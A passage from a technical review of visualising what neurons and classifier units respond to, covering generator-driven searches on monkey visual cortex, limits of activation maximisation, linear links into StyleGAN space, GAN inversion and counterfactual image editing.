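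For one neuron, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the neuron responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos. Another site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown than to any generated image, and the images generated for that site somewhat resembled that person.

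Nobody knows what an IT neuron should respond to, so Ponce and colleagues also tested the method on neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. These neurons respond to edges at particular angles, which researchers can measure separately with striped patterns. In six experiments, the average correlation between the angles in the generated images and the measured angles was 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

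To test whether a picture generated for an IT neuron predicted the neuron's responses to new photographs, researchers ranked the photographs by how similar their fc6 activations in AlexNet were to the generated picture's. The neurons responded most to the generated picture, less to the most similar photographs, and least to those in the middle and at the far end of the ranking.

Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, measured how well the search works by running it on units of artificial networks as if they were neurons, without using their weights. For CaffeNet's goldfish unit, the search reached an activation of 72.42 after 500 generations of 20 images. The best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs reached 30.67, and the best of all 1.4 million reached 40.55. Across six ImageNet networks, the search produced higher activations than the best photograph for most units in every layer tested,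 except the early layers of two networks.

*Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019), an earlier version of the study, tested what the generator contributes by also running the genetic algorithm on raw pixels. Without the generator, the algorithm did poorly for units in late layers but equally well for units in the second convolutional layer. Units in that layer respond to simple patterns that are easy to find, whereas for later layers the generator makes the search feasible.

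Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream*, repeated such searches more than 250 times in two monkeys, using a newer algorithm that keeps adjusting the distribution from which it draws new codes. In the two monkeys, the final images evoked stronger responses than the first generation in 97% and 91% of experiments at the border of V1 and the next area, V2, and in 71% and 83% of experiments in IT. IT sites took about 17 generations to reach half of their final response, compared with 11 for the early sites. Early sites mostly produced black-and-white contours, and IT sites produced shapes resembling faces, bodies and fruit.

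### Two generators, one neuron

All these experiments used one family of generators. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two generators on the same neurons at the same time: the fc6 generator, known as DeePSim, and BigGAN. DeePSim tends to produce textures without whole objects, while BigGAN, whose code has only 256 numbers, nearly always draws an object. BigGAN's images are much closer to ImageNet photographs (an FID of 10, compared with 197 for DeePSim), but DeePSim reproduces arbitrary photographs far more faithfully.

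They mixed the images from both searches in random order, so that changes in the monkey's attention or the recording affected both alike. They kept 154 paired searches in two monkeys, on sites in V1, in V4 (an intermediate area) and in the posterior part of IT (PIT). A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above that of the first two generations:

| Area | Texture generator succeeded | Object generator succeeded | Stronger response after the search |
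|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Texture |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | Texture |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | No significant difference |

Before optimisation, BigGAN's images drew stronger responses than texture images in all three areas. In V1 and V4, the texture images caught up within a few generations and then pulled ahead. In PIT, when both searches succeeded, the object search was faster, taking about 18 generations to make 80% of its gain, compared with 22 for the texture search.

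PIT sites responded about equally to texture and object images when all spikes over the whole window were counted, but which images drew the stronger response changed over time. The sites fired more for texture images from 50 to 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and more for object images from 110 milliseconds on. V4 sites responded more strongly to texture images from 50 to 110 milliseconds, and about equally to both afterwards.

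For one PIT site, the texture search produced a curved brown surface and the object search produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the site responded about equally to both. The two pictures share a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in the second. Someone who had used only BigGAN might have called the site a bird detector.

Wang and Ponce found such overlaps across many sites. They estimated which image regions accounted for a site's responses, and the resulting maps for the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites. Whole images were only slightly more similar for the same site than for different sites (0.414 compared with 0.397). The overlap is modest, and using two generators narrows down what a neuron responds to but doesn't fully identify it.

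In artificial networks, by contrast, texture images produced higher activations than object images in every layer, even the final one that outputs the classes, although the gap was smaller there. Wang and Ponce attribute this to the known bias of such networks towards texture. Another possibility is that DeePSim is easier to steer. They reject that explanation for the brain, because it predicts an advantage for DeePSim in every area and PIT showed none. In the artificial networks, however, DeePSim had an advantage in every layer, so both explanations fit. The two generators also differ in design, training and size of code, and the study did not separate the effects of these differences.

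### How far to trust the pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that activation maximisation can mislead even when nothing seems wrong with the picture. They first built networks that deceive it. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the images that occur during a search. With a large constant k, a new unit A combines them:

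$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max(0,\,F-k(1-E))$$

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During a search, E is 0 and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues installed such circuits for the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without any loss of accuracy. A company could in principle use these methods to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relies on visualisations.

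They then asked whether ordinary networks show a similar split. A visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats. They compared activations layer by layer and scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers of an unmodified Inception-V1, visualisations scored close to 0, so a cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza. The score rose only in the last third.

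Geirhos and colleagues argue that knowing a function's maximum gives very little information about the rest of it. Suppose two units both have their highest activation, 1, on one picture and their lowest, 0, on another. The first unit is near 0 for everything except close copies of the first picture, while the second is near 1 for everything except close copies of the second picture. Their visualisations are identical, although they behave in nearly opposite ways. The researchers proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing both extremes doesn't guarantee that you can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside real images.

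The proof concerns the worst case, and trained units need not behave that way. In the experiments by Ponce and colleagues, a neuron's generated picture did help to predict its responses to new photographs. One can also measure how the response changes away from the maximum. Wang and Ponce started from the end point of a BigGAN search, moved the code along 10 to 20 perpendicular directions and recorded how the firing rate changed. After successful searches, 52% of the directions that had a significant effect gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After weak searches, the shares were 25% and 36%, which suggests that those searches had stopped before reaching a peak.

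In their experiment on unmodified networks, Geirhos and colleagues tested only pictures made without a generator. A generator's images look more like photographs, so they might pass through the early layers more normally. This would have to be measured for each generator, and the same comparison of activations is a simple way to do it. A good score would still not make a visualisation trustworthy, because Geirhos and colleagues present the check as necessary but not sufficient.

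### What has replaced GANs

Much recent work does without a generator. Zhu and Cangelosi represent the image by its frequencies instead of its pixels and apply random shifts, rotations and changes of scale at every step, which removes patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. The method works on convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, though the pictures it produces for the transformer are more diffuse. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) is designed to avoid the repetitive and unrecognisable images that such methods often produce, by matching the distribution of the picture's features to that of real images.

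Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, fitted a linear model that predicts human brain-scan responses from the activations of Inception V3, then searched for images that maximise the predicted response. When they showed the images to two people in the scanner, four of five targeted brain regions responded most to the images made for them, though for one person only one of these differences was statistically significant. The method needs neither a generator nor hours of live feedback, but it depends on how well the linear model predicts brain responses.

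Where researchers still want a generator, they often use a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the text prompt given to Stable Diffusion until the resulting image activates chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues object in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that a prompt can only steer towards things that words describe, while many units respond to patterns that have no name.

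A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now train a sparse autoencoder and study its features instead. This network re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) applied pixel-based activation maximisation to such features in a small classifier and obtained, for instance, the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik also tested the features by editing the classifier's weights. Suppressing the "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other classes almost unaffected, which is direct evidence that the classifier used that feature.

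Zhou and colleagues combine both changes. They sample images from

$$q(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where p(x) is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images, s(x) the activation of a feature and β the strength of the pull. The formula has the same structure as that of the Plug and Play networks, with the activation in place of the logarithm of the classifier's probability. Zhou and colleagues sample because the single image that maximises an activation can be as unrepresentative of the images that usually activate the feature as the centre of a Gaussian is of random codes.

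Zhou and colleagues tested the diffusion method on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision network, and tuned each method they compared to reach a similar activation. Four people and two language models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a common theme. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the diffusion method, 1.95 for one that searches over prompts and 1.92 for one that optimises a single image. These ratings measure how easily people can read the images, and the network may still process them differently from photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model favours natural-looking pictures and may therefore miss unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses.

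## Can a classifier's activations be translated into latent codes?

Activation maximisation requires a new search for every unit, and the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet, has 2,048 units. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) replaces the search with a linear formula that converts ResNet-50's activations into codes in a generator's W space. The generator can then turn any pattern of activations into an image. Fitting the formula takes little computation and leaves both networks unchanged, whereas StylEx trains a generator for each classifier.

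### A generator for all of ImageNet

The generator has to be able to produce whatever the classifier distinguishes. Earlier StyleGANs did well on portraits but poorly on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) attributes this more to the training method than to the architecture. StyleGAN-XL was trained in stages, starting at 16 by 16 pixels. Its random code z was shortened to 64 numbers because earlier research had estimated that ImageNet pictures vary in only about 40 independent ways, while the intermediate code w kept its 512 numbers. At 256 by 256 pixels, StyleGAN-XL has an FID of 2.30, compared with 49.20 for StyleGAN2 (lower is better).

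Its training relies on other classifiers in three ways. The generator receives each class as an average of a pretrained classifier's activations, the discriminators work on features from two pretrained networks, and another classifier is used to penalise the generator for images classified wrongly. Part of the structure of W therefore comes from classifiers, so it is less surprising that ResNet-50's activations match it.

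### Fitting the link

Wehrheim and colleagues call the translation a linking network and build it as follows:

1. Choose several classes, such as five dog breeds, and generate 5,000 images of each with StyleGAN-XL, all of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly. Keep the code w of every image.
2. Feed the images to ResNet-50 and record the 2,048 penultimate activations h.
3. Use linear regression to find the matrix A and the constants b that best predict w from h:

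$$\tilde w=f(h)=Ah+b$$

The matrix A has 512 rows and 2,048 columns, or about a million weights. To turn a pattern of activations into an image, one computes w̃ from it and feeds w̃ to the synthesis network.

A linear formula can only work if the two spaces arrange images in similar ways. To test this, Wehrheim and colleagues repeatedly sampled images from five random ImageNet classes. Clustering the images without their labels recovered the classes about equally well from w and from h. The similarities between pairs of images in w were also highly correlated with those in h.

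Both tests mainly measure class, because about four in five pairs in such a sample come from different classes. Two spaces that matched only in how they group images by class would still score well. To show what a unit responds to, the link also has to recover differences within a class, such as the length of a pug's snout.

The full cycle is a better test. Wehrheim and colleagues generated new images, recorded the classifier's activations for them, translated these into codes and generated a second image from each code. The second image looked very similar to the first, and the error in the code was close to zero and significantly smaller than for randomly selected images. Random images are an easy comparison, though, because a link that returned the average pug code for every pug would probably also have a smaller error than they do, while recovering nothing about the individual dog.

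In the supplement to *Linking in Style*, small neural networks with a hidden layer translated ResNet-50's activations no better than the linear formula. The formula also did well for AlexNet, but the small networks did better for DenseNet-201.

Dado, Papale and colleagues (2024), in *Brain2GAN*, found a similar linear relation in a macaque's brain. They recorded from 960 electrode channels in V1, V4 and IT while the monkey looked at faces from StyleGAN3 and natural images from StyleGAN-XL. Codes in W predicted the responses better than codes in Z, and better than the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They also fitted a decoder from the responses to w, and the generator used its output to reconstruct images the monkey had seen that weren't used to fit the decoder. StyleGAN3 learned its faces without pretrained classifiers, so the usefulness of W for linear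 translation doesn't depend entirely on StyleGAN-XL's training.

### Changing one unit

To find out what a unit represents, Wehrheim and colleagues took one image's activations and raised that unit in steps from its lowest recorded value to its highest, keeping the other 2,047 units fixed. They generated an image at each step. Varying one unit, for example, changed the size of the cap in several kinds of fungi.

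Looking through 2,048 such sequences for every image is impractical, so the researchers automated the measurement. They labelled the parts of the animal in five images per class and trained a small network to find the same parts in any generated image. Dogs have nine labels: nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail. For each part they measured area, brightness, entropy (how uneven the texture is), elongation and angle, which gives 45 numbers per dog image.

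A sparsity score then shows whether a unit changes one part or many. If x lists the changes in k measurements, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{\sqrt{k}-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{k}-1}$$

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose that a unit changes the area of the ears by 4, that of the head by 3 and that of the other seven parts by 0. Then ‖x‖₁ = 7, ‖x‖₂ = √(16 + 9) = 5 and their ratio is 1.4. With k = 9, the score is (3 − 1.4)/(3 − 1) = 0.8. A unit that changed only the ears would score 1, and one that changed all nine parts equally would score 0. The score ignores the size of the changes, so a unit with a barely visible effect on the ears also scores 1.

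In ResNet-50, a few units had very narrow effects, such as longer legs or larger ears, but most had broader ones. Units that changed the snout often changed the ears and head too. The effects of all the units on a given measurement roughly followed a bell curve, with no separate group of specialised units. Wehrheim and colleagues conclude that several units probably represent a feature together. A unit's effect could also depend on the class. One unit controlled the size of the cap in three kinds of fungi and its colour in a fourth, the stinkhorn.

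Since most units respond to a mix of concepts, one could change a sparse autoencoder's feature instead of a single unit, and the link would translate that change just as easily. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that such features can steer the images a diffusion model generates.

Wehrheim and colleagues also fed each redrawn image back to ResNet-50 to see whether its prediction had changed. They called a unit relevant to a class if changing it shifted the probability of that class by more than 0.15 on average over 100 images. Some units were relevant to one dog breed and a few to several, but no single unit mattered much for Border Collies. Across four kinds of fungi, only one unit passed the threshold, and only for the bolete.

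### Moving towards another class

The link can also draw counterfactual images. The search looks for a shift Δ in the activations that minimises

$$L=-\ell_{\text{target}}(h+\Delta)+0.6\,\ell_{\text{orig}}(h+\Delta)-10\cos\big(f(h),f(h+\Delta)\big)$$

The first term raises the logit of the target class, the second lowers that of the original class, and the third keeps the translated code pointing in nearly the same direction, so the dog remains recognisable. If the cosine falls from 1 to 0.9, the third term rises by 1, which cancels a one-point gain in the target logit. Wehrheim and colleagues chose the weights 0.6 and 10 by experiment. The search stops when ResNet-50 assigns the generated image to the target class, or after 2,000 steps.

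Along the path from one breed to another, the probability of the target class jumped between neighbouring images that looked the same. In measurements of the dog's parts, the ears grew steadily from pug to Chihuahua, while their brightness levelled off after the predicted class changed. From Border Collie to Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the change in predicted class.

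The jump could occur even if the classifier noticed nothing that people missed. With two classes, if the difference between their logits rises evenly from −3 to 3, the probability of one class rises from 5% to 95%, fastest near the middle. Plotting the logits would show whether the classifier's response is abrupt. The switch from one fungus to another was more gradual.

### Does the picture show the unit?

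In these experiments, ResNet-50's response to the redrawn picture is trustworthy because the classifier processed that picture. It is harder to show that the picture represents the chosen unit. With a linear link, raising a unit always moves w in the direction of that unit's column in A, and least squares can estimate this direction poorly when units are correlated.

Suppose units 1 and 2 have equal activations in every training image, and one number in w is always twice that activation. Weights of 2 and 0 fit perfectly, as do 1 and 1, or 50 and −48, and the full cycle works equally well with all three pairs. However, raising unit 1 alone by 1 changes that number by 2, 1 or 50, depending on the pair. Real units are never exactly equal, but when two are close, chance details of the training images can determine the weights. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the single-unit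 pictures are right. One remedy is to fit the link again on fresh images and keep only the units whose directions stay the same. Another is to penalise large weights, which in this example would favour 1 and 1.

The difference in size between the two spaces causes another problem. A has 2,048 columns of 512 numbers each, so some units' directions in W must be combinations of other units' directions, even if the units do different things in the classifier. There are also at least 2,048 − 512 = 1,536 independent ways to change the activations without changing the picture. A unit can also look mixed because of the generator. Sauer and colleagues found StyleGAN-XL harder to edit through W than StyleGAN2, so StyleGAN-XL may be unable to lengthen a dog's ears without changing the head.

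Changing one unit while fixing all the others can also produce a combination of activations that no image would cause. The link still turns this combination into a code, and the generator may draw a plausible dog from it. *Readout Representation* (2025) altered features by increasing amounts and reconstructed an image from each version without a pretrained generator. With features from CLIP, the result was often a single uniform colour, which is easy to recognise as a failure.

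Feeding the redrawn image to the classifier would show whether the chosen unit has risen by the intended amount and the others have stayed the same. Wehrheim and colleagues report the new class probability but not the unit's new activation. Because the final layer is linear, raising one unit alone changes each logit by the size of the increase times the unit's weight for that class, which can be calculated without the generator. If the redrawn image changes the logits very differently, its effect doesn't come from that unit alone.

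They checked counterfactuals more carefully. When they measured how many units a counterfactual direction involves, they fed the generated images back into the classifier and reported only directions it could reach. This check is needed because the cosine term doesn't penalise changes that the link ignores, so the search can raise the target logit without altering the picture.

They also ran the procedure in the opposite direction. They kept z fixed, switched the class in StyleGAN-XL, generated images from points along the line between the two codes in W, and looked for the classifier units that changed most. Every pattern of activations then comes from an actual image, but more features change at once, and the class change reflects what the generator has learned rather than what the classifier has.

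### Where the link applies

Wehrheim and colleagues used only generated images, because current generators don't capture the full variety of real ones. StyleGAN-XL's recall of 0.53 at 256 by 256 pixels suggests that it cannot approximate nearly half of real photographs. The researchers also studied groups of similar classes, and expect that a link fitted to more diverse classes would emphasise coarse differences. The method does not currently work for vision transformers. Because they fitted the link only to images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, it is poorly suited to explaining the classifier's mistakes.

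### Drawing many pictures from one set of activations

The link produces one picture per pattern of activations, so a viewer cannot tell which details come from the activations and which the link or the generator filled in. To address this, *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) trains a diffusion model that takes the 2,048 activations as an extra input and can draw many different images from them. The activations probably encode the features that all these images share and not the ones that vary.

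Bordes and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained with labels to self-supervised ones, which learn from unlabelled images, often by matching altered copies of the same picture. The supervised network's activations constrained the image's appearance much less. To check the generated images, they fed them back into the network and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their activations were to those of each generated image. The photograph that had supplied the original activations had an average rank of 1.00 for Dino, a self-supervised network, and 5.65 for the supervised one. The single-unit pictures lack a check of this kind, though this one covers only unaltered activations.

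In another experiment, they turned a photograph of a dog into an adversarial example for the supervised network. The diffusion model then generated lions from the supervised network's activations, but it kept generating dogs from those of the self-supervised networks until the alteration became visible.

The drawback is cost, because Bordes and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model for each representation. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, saved some of this by adding a trainable branch to an existing diffusion model, which took two graphics processors 45 to 60 hours per classifier. They used the activations before pooling, the step that averages them over the image and discards their positions. Their method also works for SwinV2, a vision transformer. They compared the classifier's top prediction for each original with its top prediction for the redrawn image:

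| Classifier | Same top class, before pooling | Same top class, after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

Wehrheim and colleagues translate ResNet-50's pooled activations. These activations fully determine the logits, so the 22% figure must reflect the diffusion model's failure to use them, not missing information. Simply naming the class in a text prompt produced images that ResNet-50 classified correctly 68% of the time.

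Neukirch and colleagues also blended the activations of two photographs and generated images from the blends. When they fed these images back through the classifier, the resulting activations typically matched the intended ones worst for an equal blend, which suggests that the average of two photographs' activations often corresponds to no real image. Weakening a feature worked better than strengthening it, perhaps because strengthening pushed the activations beyond the range seen in training. They recommend a way to detect such activations before trusting the images.

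Newer generators need no translation because they work directly in another network's activation space. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) generates features of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, and turns them into pixels with a pretrained decoder. Researchers had considered such decoding impractical because DINOv2's training discourages it from keeping details such as exact colours. The decoding is now accurate for images like those in the training data, but it can distort the colours of others. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) divides the task into stages that each reverse one part of the encoding network. In its examples, images matched by their early-layer activations shared colour and texture, while images matched by their deep-layer activations more often shared a class. The generator therefore supplies much of the colour and texture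 in a picture made from deep activations alone.

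## How is a real image edited until a classifier's decision changes?

Wehrheim and colleagues worked with generated images, whose codes they already had. A real photograph comes without a code, so a counterfactual search has to start by finding one through inversion.

### Finding a code for a photograph

One way to invert a photograph is to treat the code as the unknown and improve it step by step. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, did this with a StyleGAN trained on portraits. They kept the generator fixed and followed the gradient of

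$$\min_w\; L_{\text{percept}}(G(w),x)+\frac{1}{N}\|G(w)-x\|_2^2$$

where x is the photograph and N is the number of values in it. The first term compares the activations of the two images in four layers of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and the second compares their pixels.

Searching W directly did not give reasonable results. StyleGAN normally feeds the same 512-number code to all 18 layers, but Abdal and colleagues gave each layer its own code. Each code in this larger space, W+, has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. Codes in W+ reproduced faces faithfully, apart from some smoothing. They also gave fairly good copies of cats, paintings and cars, although the generator had been trained only on human faces.

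Because of this flexibility, a code that closely reproduces an image may not lie in a region where the generator's semantic directions work. When Abdal and colleagues interpolated between the codes of two different kinds of object, the contours of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. They conjecture that the early layers still draw a face and the later layers paint over it.

The other way is to train an encoder, a network that takes an image and outputs its code. Once trained on many images, it needs only one pass for each new photograph. Abdal and colleagues note that encoders usually have trouble with images unlike their training data. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, still prefer them because an encoder's outputs stay within a compact region of the latent space, while optimisation can end at an arbitrary point.

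### Copying exactly or editing well

In W+, unlike in W, the 18 codes can differ from one another, and each can lie where the mapping network never puts a code. To show how this affects edits, Tov and colleagues generated a car from a code in W and inverted the picture into W+. The two codes gave nearly identical pictures, but the same edits worked well on the W code and warped the car when applied to the W+ code.

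The distortion-editability trade-off is between distortion, the difference between the photograph and its copy, and editability, how well edits work on the code. As codes move closer to W, edits work better but the copies match the photographs less closely.

Their encoder, e4e, uses two penalties to keep its codes near W. It outputs one code and a small offset for each further layer:

$$E(x)=(w,\;w+\Delta_1,\;\dots,\;w+\Delta_{N-1})$$

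N is the number of layers. The first penalty keeps the offsets short. The second comes from a discriminator that learns to tell the encoder's codes from the mapping network's, and it pushes each code into the region the generator was trained on.

Tov and colleagues compared e4e with the same encoder trained without these penalties. On portraits, the penalties reduced the average spread of the codes across layers from 325 to 20 but raised the LPIPS distance between photograph and copy from 0.17 to 0.23. On horses, they raised the LPIPS distance from 0.36 to 0.45. Tov and colleagues asked 87 people which of two edited images looked more realistic, and 82 to 87% chose e4e's, depending on what the images showed. The other encoder had better FID scores on edited faces, which they attribute to FID's sensitivity to distortion.

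The lost details can matter more for explaining a classifier than these averages suggest. In one example, the encoder without penalties kept a horse's saddle but gave the horse an unrealistic head. A more editable copy with a better head but no saddle would be useless for testing whether the classifier relies on saddles.

Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, avoid much of the trade-off by changing the generator. They find the best code in W, which gives an editable but inexact copy. They then freeze this code, the pivot, and adjust the generator's weights for 350 steps until the pivot produces the photograph. An optional penalty limits changes to images from other codes. They compared the methods on 1,000 celebrity portraits, measuring identity with a face recognition network:

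| Method | LPIPS to the photograph | Identity similarity | Head rotation from the same edit | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation in W | 0.40 | 0.80 | 15.0° | about 1 minute |
| Optimisation in W+ | 0.34 | 0.85 | 11.2° | 4.5 minutes |
| e4e encoder | 0.40 | 0.75 | 14.6° | under 1 second |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.09 | 0.90 | 14.9° | under 3 minutes |

Pivotal tuning reconstructs the original image most accurately, and its edits are about as strong as those made by inversion into W. Its advantage in preserving identity shrinks when every method turns the head by the same 10 degrees, where identity similarity is 0.78 for pivotal tuning and 0.77 for W+.

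Tuning can also make explanations incomplete. It stores the missing details in the generator's weights, so a search that changes only the latent code may be unable to remove them. If a classifier depends on face paint that the tuned weights supply, the search could miss that dependence.

### Checking the starting score

A reconstruction that looks right to a person can still get a different score from the classifier. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructed ImageNet photographs from a classifier's outputs. The reconstructions were of high quality, but when the classifier had labelled the original correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same label only 49% of the time. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the figure was 54%. GAN inversion may well do better because it works from the whole photograph,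 not just the classifier's outputs.

*PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with a diffusion model, makes the necessary check by comparing the classifier's logits for the original and the inverted image. The differences are close to zero. *Explaining in Style* trains StylEx with a loss term that penalises any difference between the classifier's output for the photograph and its output for the copy. This requires training the generator for that classifier.

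If the generator was trained without the classifier, it makes sense to report the classifier's scores for the photograph, the generator's copy of it and the edited image. The edit accounts only for the change in score between the copy and the edited image.

### What the search minimises

With a starting code w, a counterfactual search looks for a new code w′. A general objective adds two terms to Freiesleben's formula for counterfactuals:

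$$\min_{w'}\; L_{\text{cls}}\big(f(G(w')),y_{\text{des}}\big)+\lambda_1\|w'-w\|^2+\lambda_2\,d\big(G(w'),G(w)\big)+\lambda_3\,\big(1-\cos(R(G(w')),R(G(w)))\big)$$

The first term favors the desired label and the third penalizes the distance between the images, both as in that formula. The second keeps the new code close to the old one. The last term preserves identity by comparing the two images' activations in a recognition network R. Each λ sets a term's weight, and a method can leave terms out. *LeapFactual* gives a general form with only the first and third. The distances are measured from the copy G(w) instead of the photograph, because otherwise the search would partly be correcting errors in the inversion.

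Suppose that a classifier with two classes gives the copy a probability of 0.9 for "old". The logit is

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.2$$

and the boundary between the classes lies at a logit of 0, where the probability is 0.5. If the logit falls by 0.5 for every unit step along the steepest direction, the boundary is 2.2/0.5 = 4.4 steps away. After two steps the probability is 0.77, after four it is 0.55, and after five it is 0.43, so the label has changed.

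Using the probability instead of the logit would give a bad estimate of the number of steps. At 0.9 the probability falls by only 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045 per step, so the drop of 0.4 needed to reach 0.5 would seem to take almost nine steps. If the classifier is more confident, with a logit of 10, the probability falls by about 0.00002 per step, and a search that follows its gradient barely moves. *LeapFactual* lists such vanishing gradients among the main weaknesses of searches that optimise a code.

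An error in the starting score also changes the answer. If the photograph scores 0.9 but the copy scores 0.8, the copy's logit is 1.4 and the boundary is only 2.8 steps away. Someone comparing the photograph directly with the final image would conclude that the edit lowered the logit by 2.2, although inversion caused 0.8 of that drop.

In a real network the slope changes along the way, so 4.4 steps is only an estimate. If the codes are Gaussian, moving that far can also take a code into a region of latent space where the generator had little training, as happened with the longest edits by Shen and colleagues.

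### One direction for a score

A separate search for each image produces a separate explanation for each image. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, instead learned a single direction θ that raises a score for any starting code. Their scorer A was MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember a picture. The direction minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\alpha}\Big[\big(A(G(z+\alpha\theta,y))-(A(G(z,y))+\alpha)\big)^2\Big]$$

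Here y is the ImageNet class of the generated picture, and α is the intended change in its score. If a picture of a cheeseburger scores 0.6 and α is 0.2, the picture generated from the shifted code should score 0.8. The class stays the same, so the direction can't make a picture more memorable by replacing a tree with a person.

Training changes only θ, a vector with as many numbers as the code. The generator (BigGAN) and the scorer stay fixed. Goetschalckx and colleagues used 400,000 random codes, each with a random class and a random α between −0.5 and 0.5. This takes little computation compared with training a GAN, and researchers can study another property by swapping in a different differentiable scorer.

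GANalyze tested the direction on 1,500 new codes with α between −0.2 and 0.2. MemNet's memorability score rose by 0.68 for each unit of α, so the direction produced about two thirds of the requested change in the score. The pictures with higher scores tended to be brighter and less cluttered, with a larger, more central object. In a memory test, the odds that a person recognised a repeated picture roughly doubled from the lowest α to the highest, which supports MemNet as a model of human memory.

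GANalyze worked only on images the generator had made. Goetschalckx and colleagues noted that editing photographs would require an encoder. The inversion methods above can now supply the latent code for a photograph, if such a method exists for the generator in use.

*Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) uses several directions instead of GANalyze's one. It reports slopes of 0.901 for memorability and 0.615 for aesthetics, compared with 0.522 and 0.268 for GANalyze. But Goetschalckx and colleagues, who developed GANalyze, had measured its aesthetics slope at 0.72, higher than the newer method's. The slopes evidently depend a good deal on the test, so the gain from using several directions is uncertain.

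### A generator with a dial for the prediction

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, don't search for a direction at all. They train a generator that takes the desired prediction as an input, so that a user can turn the classifier's output up or down like a dial. For a classifier f with two classes, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the range of probabilities from 0 to 1 into equal bins.
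2. Pass the photograph x through an encoder E, which produces a code.
3. Choose a change δ in the probability and find the bin c that contains f(x) + δ.
4. Give the generator the code and the bin, and it draws the altered image:

$$x_\delta=G\big(E(x),\,c_f(x,\delta)\big)$$

With bins 0.1 wide, for example, a photograph that the classifier gives a 0.25 probability of "smiling" falls into the third bin. To request 0.85, we give the generator the photograph's code and the ninth bin. Going through the bins in order produces a series of pictures in which the smile gradually appears.

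Three kinds of loss train the system. An adversarial loss pushes the generated images to look like real images from the same bin. A second loss penalises the difference between the requested probability, f(x) + δ, and the one the classifier outputs for the altered image. The third penalises pixel changes when the generator should return the original image, which happens when δ is 0 or when the generator is reversing an earlier change.

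The encoder, generator and discriminator train from scratch, while the classifier stays fixed. The method needs the classifier's output and gradient but not its internal activations. The encoder is trained as part of the system, so a real photograph needs no separate inversion step. However, each classifier requires a new GAN, and Singla and colleagues worked with images of only 128 by 128 pixels.

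They tested the system on classifiers of smiling and youth, trained on about 200,000 celebrity portraits, and on one for enlarged hearts, trained on chest X-rays. The classifier's output followed the requested probability almost perfectly for age and less closely for the other two. They also compared the images with those of xGEM, an earlier method that uses a variational autoencoder:

| | Smiling | Young | Enlarged heart |
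|---|---|---|---|
| FID, xGEM | 106.3 | 117.9 | 326.3 |
| FID, Progressive Exaggeration | 35.8 | 53.4 | 58.1 |
| Same person according to face recognition, xGEM | 0% | 0% | – |
| Same person according to face recognition, Progressive Exaggeration | 85.3% | 72.2% | – |

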